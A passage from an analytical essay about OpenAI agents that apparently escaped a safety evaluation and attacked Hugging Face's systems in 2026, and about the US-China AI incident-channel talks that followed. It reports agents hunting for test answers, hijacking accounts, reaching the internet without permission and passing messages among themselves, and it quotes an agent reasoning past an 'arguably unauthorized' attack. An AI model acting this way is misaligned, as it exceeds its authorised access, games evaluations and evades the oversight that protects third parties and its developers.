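Those records also gave unusually good evidence of motive. OpenAI had kept the text in which its models reason before acting, and it showed agents hunting for the answers to the test they were taking. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and considered the risk, but stayed focused on the goal. Hugging Face's evidence was consistent with this. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write its technical account, told Forlini that the agent only ever simulated destructive commands to the cloud servers. Delangue said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according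 to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI had less to lose by confessing than the Soviet government did over Sverdlovsk. It faced embarrassment and possibly lawsuits, but it had broken no arms treaty, and the police already had Hugging Face's complaint. Its record on smaller incidents is less reassuring. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes evidence from the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller that the agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. Two outside experts agreed that the activity fitted OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said it had disclosed the May event and told Hugging Face privately about the rest, but Reuters also found that it had acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties reported them. An AI company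 can lose track of its own agents, so it may be a poor source of early warning even when it isn't trying to hide anything.

### The models or the company

OpenAI's announcement started an argument about blame. In an Associated Press report carried by The Korea Times, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected that describing an agent as acting on its own made OpenAI look less responsible than it was. He called switching off safeguards "a human decision" and said the system had followed its instructions. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University focused more on the agents' independence. He compared the test to locking a student in a room with orders to be as bad as possible, then returning after the weekend to find the room empty.

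Cools and Shea-Blymyer disagree less than it seems, because Cools was talking about who should answer for the attack and Shea-Blymyer about how much of it the agents had worked out for themselves. OpenAI had told its models to attempt difficult attacks and had turned off the usual protections to see how good the models were, but it had not told them to attack Hugging Face. A government could see these facts as both negligence by a company and a hazard of the technology, much as Western governments saw Chernobyl.

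The headlines described the incident in very different terms. In its headline, OpenAI announced a partnership with Hugging Face "to address security incident during model evaluation". The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) titled his post *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI's Cyberattack on Hugging Face*.

The evidence of carelessness grew over the summer. OpenAI admitted in its August account that in late May one of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was, and the company resumed the tests. OpenAI also called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and predicted that many other companies' models would soon be as capable. The company has an interest in making its failure look like everyone's problem, but the prediction could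 still be right. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, carried out their own investigation of what happened.

Because the company responsible was American, Americans who wanted action could press it directly. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, the leaders of a House subcommittee and fifteen state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI. Executives at other companies also pressed OpenAI for details, and it promised a technical report, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was also talking to law enforcement and other authorities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

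OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some of its most advanced training runs and promised to slow its progress when its safeguards required it. For at least a few weeks, an American company held itself back because of an accident that no foreign actor had caused. But it did so on its own, and no Chinese company accepted the same restriction.

### Plans made before the attack

Trump visited Beijing in May, and the two governments agreed there to start an official dialogue on AI. South China Morning Post (2026) reported Beijing's confirmation on 19 May. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an Agence France-Presse report, quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the governments would set up a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models."

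Both countries already shared this worry. That spring Anthropic had withheld a powerful model called Mythos from public release so that hackers could not exploit it, and Agence France-Presse cited this as a reason for concern about AI and cybersecurity. Analysts expected both leaders to care about AI-designed germ weapons and autonomous weapons too. AI had reached the agenda without a disaster, though Mythos may have helped put it there.

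Planning for the talks continued through the summer. On 11 July, while OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems without the public's knowledge, former American officials argued for the talks in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Their reasoning was competitive, since they thought discussing AI safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses.

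On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its agents were behind the attack, Reuters reported that the two governments planned to hold the talks in September, before a visit by Xi. They would discuss the risks of advanced models and the tensions caused by the race to build them, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Several sources had described the plan to Reuters, so the plan is very unlikely to have been a response to that day's news.

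According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. But the two governments had agreed on the dialogue two months before the conference, which weakens this explanation. The commentators' prediction that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI despite the talks was more accurate.

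The dispute over copied models was the main danger to the talks that summer. The talks still went ahead on schedule, less than two weeks after American agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies.

### A proposal in New York and a channel in Washington

Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September. The Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent said it was "very important" for the two leading AI powers to become more transparent to each other, and he presented the idea as a way to communicate, not a treaty. Greer said that export controls on chips, which Beijing most wanted to reopen, were not up for discussion.

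China did not say at first whether it accepted the American proposal. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", and Stanciuc noted that the Chinese account listed AI among other subjects without mentioning the proposal. Six days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The summit produced no major breakthrough.

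The White House said that the two presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", and it used that term in the name of the talks, though Chinese accounts kept referring to AI. Trump made clear that the new channel did not mean a slowdown, saying that Saturday that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that he also didn't want to share the American technological lead with China. These positions allowed him to agree to exchange warnings but left little room for a joint limit.

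Progress after that was slow. In a November speech, Bessent said the governments were still setting up the channel, which would let either side promptly warn the other, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was quoting a public speech to an American organisation.

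### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, Washington had restricted the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

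Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese readout also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI and drugs, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Nothing in these summaries commits either country to minimum guardrails, a basic set of safety rules for its models. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* came out after the meeting, so it is hard to tell whether Trump accepted even the general language.

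Neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese readout mentioned chips. Trump suggested to Fox News that week that the United States might let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. By early December the two governments were still arguing over the new rule, and the presidents were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

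### Whether the attack caused the talks

The attack did not cause the dialogue, because the agreement in May came first, but it could have affected the content. In May Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. By September the American side had proposed mutual warnings about serious incidents, and it reportedly also meant to raise cyberattacks by AI and the misuse of agents. The July attack by agents that had escaped a test is an obvious reason for the change.

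There is no direct proof of this. In his quoted explanations in September and November, Bessent talked about transparency, shared risks and misunderstandings, and did not mention Hugging Face. Outsiders made the link. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason for a warning would be an agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission in either country. Players in RAND's rogue-agent exercise had already asked for a back channel to Beijing the year before, so Bessent's officials could have come up with the idea without the attack.

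The trade truce explains much of the timing of the governments' meetings. It was due to end on 10 November, the same people negotiated trade and AI, and at the September summit the two presidents extended it to 10 January 2027. Washington and Beijing both needed a summit that looked successful, and an incident channel was attractive to announce because neither had to give up anything it wanted to keep. But this doesn't explain why they chose AI incidents over other subjects that would also have required little of them. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was a much easier topic than AI.

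The leaders' rapport probably helped keep the talks going. Xi had never welcomed a foreign leader at the airport before he met Trump's plane in Shenzhen, and CNA quoted an analyst who said Beijing saw Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington. Another analyst thought Trump had less room to keep his promises after the Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. A channel that depends on two men's friendship could fail when one of them leaves office, much as the American channel with Russia closed after the invasion of Ukraine. Rapport is also not necessary for an agreement on AI, since Xi made one with Joe Biden in 2024.

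The earlier plan and the truce account for the meetings, and the attack probably had some influence on what the Americans proposed at them. The attack may have given a topic to meetings that were already scheduled, whereas the Chernobyl accident in 1986 added urgency to an agreement that had already been drafted.

This case does not show how Washington would have treated the attack if the agents had been Chinese. The closest evidence is that the talks continued despite the accusations of copying and the November chip rule, and that neither softened because of the talks. The two governments kept the subjects apart, as Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested in May, when he told Agence France-Presse that separate meetings on chips might improve the atmosphere.

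### A line of communication

The two governments' only joint limit on AI came before 2026.

| Date | What the two governments agreed or announced | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons | A joint limit on one use of AI |
| May 2026 | A dialogue between the governments on AI | Talks |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI-related incidents, and more talks | Communication |
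| November 2026 | Bessent expected an exchange of good practices for testing models | Shared information, with no duty to adopt anything |
| November 2026 | The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI | A general aim, with no American text |

The 2024 agreement is a declaration with no inspectors, and it did not follow an AI accident. It had led to little further cooperation by May 2026, according to TAG24. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's modest results might be close to the most that current relations allowed. He said cooperation was harder because China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up.

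Even as a means of communication, the channel needs many arrangements that the governments have not announced. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents set out reporting duties and permanent contact points. Triolo pointed out that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks. Hugging Face did not know for five days which kind of incident it faced, so a channel that opened only after somebody had classified the incident would have missed the period when it was most useful.

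In the July attack, Washington would have had nothing to pass on through such a channel until OpenAI's alert, which came ten days after the attack began and six days after it ended. A threshold like the 1986 convention's, which covers only harm that may cross a border, might not have been met either, because OpenAI and its main victim were both American. It would have been met in a later case mentioned by VOA, in which Australia, a US ally, said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If the portal had been China's, Beijing would have had to decide whether the breach by an American company's agent was an attack or an accident, and a prompt call from Washington would have been the best evidence available.

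Telling Beijing about the Hugging Face attack in July would also have revealed that OpenAI had an unreleased model able to carry it out. The former officials in Chow's article wanted talks partly to learn such things about China, and Beijing presumably knows that. Triolo thought a channel could stay useful when tensions were high, but would last only if both sides could protect the sensitive information that passed through it.
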